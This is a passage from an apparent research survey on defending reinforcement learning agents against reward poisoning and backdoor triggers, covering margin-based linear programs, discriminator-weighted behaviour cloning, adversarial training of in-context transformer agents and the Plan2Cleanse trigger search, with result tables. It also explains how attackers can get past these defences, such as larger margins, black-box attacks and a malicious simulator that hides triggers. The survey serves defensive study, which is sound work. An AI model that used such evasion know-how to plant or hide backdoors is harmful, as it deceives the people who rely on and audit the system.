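Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses among three actions with true rewards of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The attacker wants the first action to appear better than the others by 0.1. The smallest change that achieves this raises the first reward to 0.5 and lowers the second to 0.4. An ordinary agent then always takes the first action and earns its true reward of 0.2.

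A defender who knows the margin notices that the second action's reward is exactly 0.1 below the first's, so the true rewards of the first two actions could be 0.5 − α and 0.4 + α, for any α of zero or more. Taking each action half the time earns 0.45 whatever α is, because the α terms cancel. No other policy can guarantee more. This is less than the 0.7 the agent could have earned, but much more than 0.2.

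For tasks with many states, let ψ list how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Write ψ† for the target policy's list, and ψˢᵃ for the list of a policy that differs from the target only by taking action a in state s. The defender solves

$$\max_{\psi}\;\langle \psi, \hat R\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle \psi^{sa}-\psi^\dagger,\,\psi\rangle \ge 0 \;\text{ for every suspicious pair } (s,a)$$

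where R̂ is the poisoned reward table and a pair is suspicious if it trails by exactly the margin. Standard software can solve this efficiently. Banihashem and colleagues proved that the resulting policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as it appears to earn under the poisoned ones. In a chain of four states, the attacker's policy had a true score of −0.42, the defender's 0.03 and the best policy 0.34.

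The defender has to know the transition probabilities and an upper limit on the attacker's margin. If the limit is too low, the defence chooses the attacker's policy and provides no protection. If it is too high and nobody has attacked, the agent may distrust genuine rewards, and in the example with three actions it would earn 0.45 instead of 0.5.

An attacker who knows the defender's limit can choose a larger margin, though this requires larger changes to the rewards. The defence also depends on the attacker making the smallest possible change, so it has no guarantee against, for example, Xu and colleagues' black-box attacks, which penalise actions according to a random policy. Even random noise added to the rewards after the attack made the defence less effective, because the suspicious gaps no longer matched exactly. The experiments covered only small tasks with a table of rewards, with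 neural networks left to future work.

### Datasets with unknown corruption

The owner of a dataset may not know how an attacker or a faulty sensor has corrupted it. *COPA* describes a 2021 paper, *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, that presents learning algorithms with probabilistic guarantees for linear MDPs and proves that poisoning is harder to withstand in offline learning than in online learning. Liu and colleagues object that such guarantees bound the distance from an optimal policy that nobody can attain in practice, and that an owner can't use them to predict a score.

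Pandian and Baheri propose a more practical method for behaviour cloning, which requires a separate set of trajectories known to be clean. They train a network, the discriminator, to tell these from the trajectories in the main dataset. If d is its estimate of the probability that a trajectory comes from the clean set, the trajectory's weight in training is

$$w = \min\!\Big(2,\; \max\!\Big(0.001,\; \frac{d}{1-d}\Big)\Big)$$

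A trajectory with d = 0.5 gets a weight of 1, while one with d = 0.1 gets 0.11 and has little influence on the policy.

If a share α of the dataset is corrupt, the ideal weight for a clean trajectory is at most 1/(1−α). The paper proves an error bound that doesn't depend on α as long as the cap on the weights is at least 1/(1−α). The cap of 2 meets this condition only up to 50% corruption. At 80% corruption, the ideal weight can be as high as 5.

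On four simulated walking and running tasks, the method kept more than 80% of its clean performance with up to 60% of trajectories corrupted. It beat the best of three other methods in 93% of comparisons. It also did well when every trajectory was corrupt. The theory can't explain that result, because there were no clean trajectories for the method to favour.

The method assumes that corrupt trajectories look different from clean ones, but not that the attacker alters a particular part of the data or stays within a particular bound. Pandian and Baheri tested random noise, shuffled states and inverted rewards, but not perturbations optimised to do harm while staying inconspicuous. Noise added to every demonstration would be a problem even if the discriminator detected it, because all the weights would then be low. The clean set also has to be fairly large; it was 20% of the expert trajectories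 in these experiments.

### Practising against attackers

Adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed examples, is a common defence for image classifiers. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that learn in context. Such an agent is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It uses a record of its recent states, actions and rewards to choose its next action, without updating its parameters. An attacker can therefore mislead it after training by corrupting the rewards in that record.

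The agent trains on many tasks, each with its own attacker. The attackers learn to reduce the agent's true return and are penalised if the average change in reward exceeds a budget. The agent learns to predict the best action from the corrupted record. At test time, each reward has a fixed probability of being corrupted.

Sasnauskas and colleagues report that the trained agent did significantly better under attack than standard algorithms for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, including some designed to withstand corrupted rewards. They also report that the protection extended to tasks with several states and to attackers who adapt to the agent's behaviour.

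The defence has no certificate, and it covers only rewards corrupted after training, not poison in the transformer's own training data. The developer also needs clean practice tasks with known best actions, which may be hard to obtain for a realistic problem.

### Searching for hidden triggers

Defences against backdoors in image classifiers have done poorly on agents. *Plan2Cleanse* tests one such defence, Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger and then retrains the model to ignore it. The table shows the average scores of Atari agents with a backdoor. BIRD and Provable Defense were designed for agents.

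| Defence | Pong, trigger shown | Breakout, trigger shown | Pong, no trigger | Breakout, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 16.3 | 1.00 | 22.9 |
| Neural Cleanse | −0.04 | 6.5 | 0.87 | 8.2 |
| BIRD | 0.96 | 19.9 | 0.96 | 19.9 |
| Provable Defense | 0.97 | 21.5 | 0.97 | 21.5 |
| *Plan2Cleanse* | 0.95 | 20.5 | 1.00 | 22.9 |

Neural Cleanse didn't help in Pong, and in Breakout it did more damage than the backdoor. The other three defences, BIRD, Provable Defense and *Plan2Cleanse*, restored most of the lost performance, but only *Plan2Cleanse* works without clean data.

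*Plan2Cleanse* also handles triggers that consist of an opponent's moves. The defender can't inspect the agent's parameters or training data but can run the agent in a simulator. The method treats the search for a trigger as a planning problem. It tries sequences of opponent moves, explores further around those that lower the agent's reward most, and replays the worst ones to confirm that they reliably cause a failure.

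The table shows how often the search found at least one working trigger within 1,000 episodes. PolicyCleanse, an earlier method, trains a second agent to look for triggers. The wireless tasks involve a controller for a simulated mobile network, with backdoors that vary in how readily they respond to their triggers.

| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | *Plan2Cleanse* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid race | 3% | 61% | 99.7% |
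| Four-legged "ant" race | 59% | 60% | 95% |
| Wireless, responsive backdoor | 1% | 95% | 94% |
| Wireless, moderately responsive | 2% | 48% | 91% |
| Wireless, rarely responsive | 2% | 12% | 74% |

The search found no triggers in agents without a backdoor. After deployment, the defence compares the opponent's moves with the triggers it has found. If a move is close to a trigger, the defence simulates several responses and replaces the agent's action with the best one.

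In the humanoid race, planning ahead with *Plan2Cleanse* raised the agent's win rate under attack from 35% to 53%. An agent without a backdoor won only 47% of the time, so planning ahead seems to improve play in general, and removing the backdoor's effect may account for only part of the gain. In the ant race, *Plan2Cleanse* reached a win rate of 31%, compared with 40% for PolicyCleanse, which retrains the agent.

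Replacing an action takes about 2,000 simulated steps in the two races and 600 to 1,000 in the Atari games. In the wireless network, 50 steps were enough and took 26 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for that application. The defence replans only when it detects a trigger; otherwise, the original agent acts as usual.

*Plan2Cleanse* examines only the finished agent, so it doesn't assume a limit on how much data the attacker poisoned or how much they changed it. It offers no guarantee, and its search can miss rare triggers. It can also miss a backdoor that doesn't lower the reward, such as one that leaks information while completing the task, unless the defender defines that behaviour as a failure.

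The defender also needs a simulator they can trust. In the Daze attack by Rathbun and colleagues, a malicious simulator ignores the agent's target action whenever the trigger appears, so a search in the same simulator might find nothing wrong.
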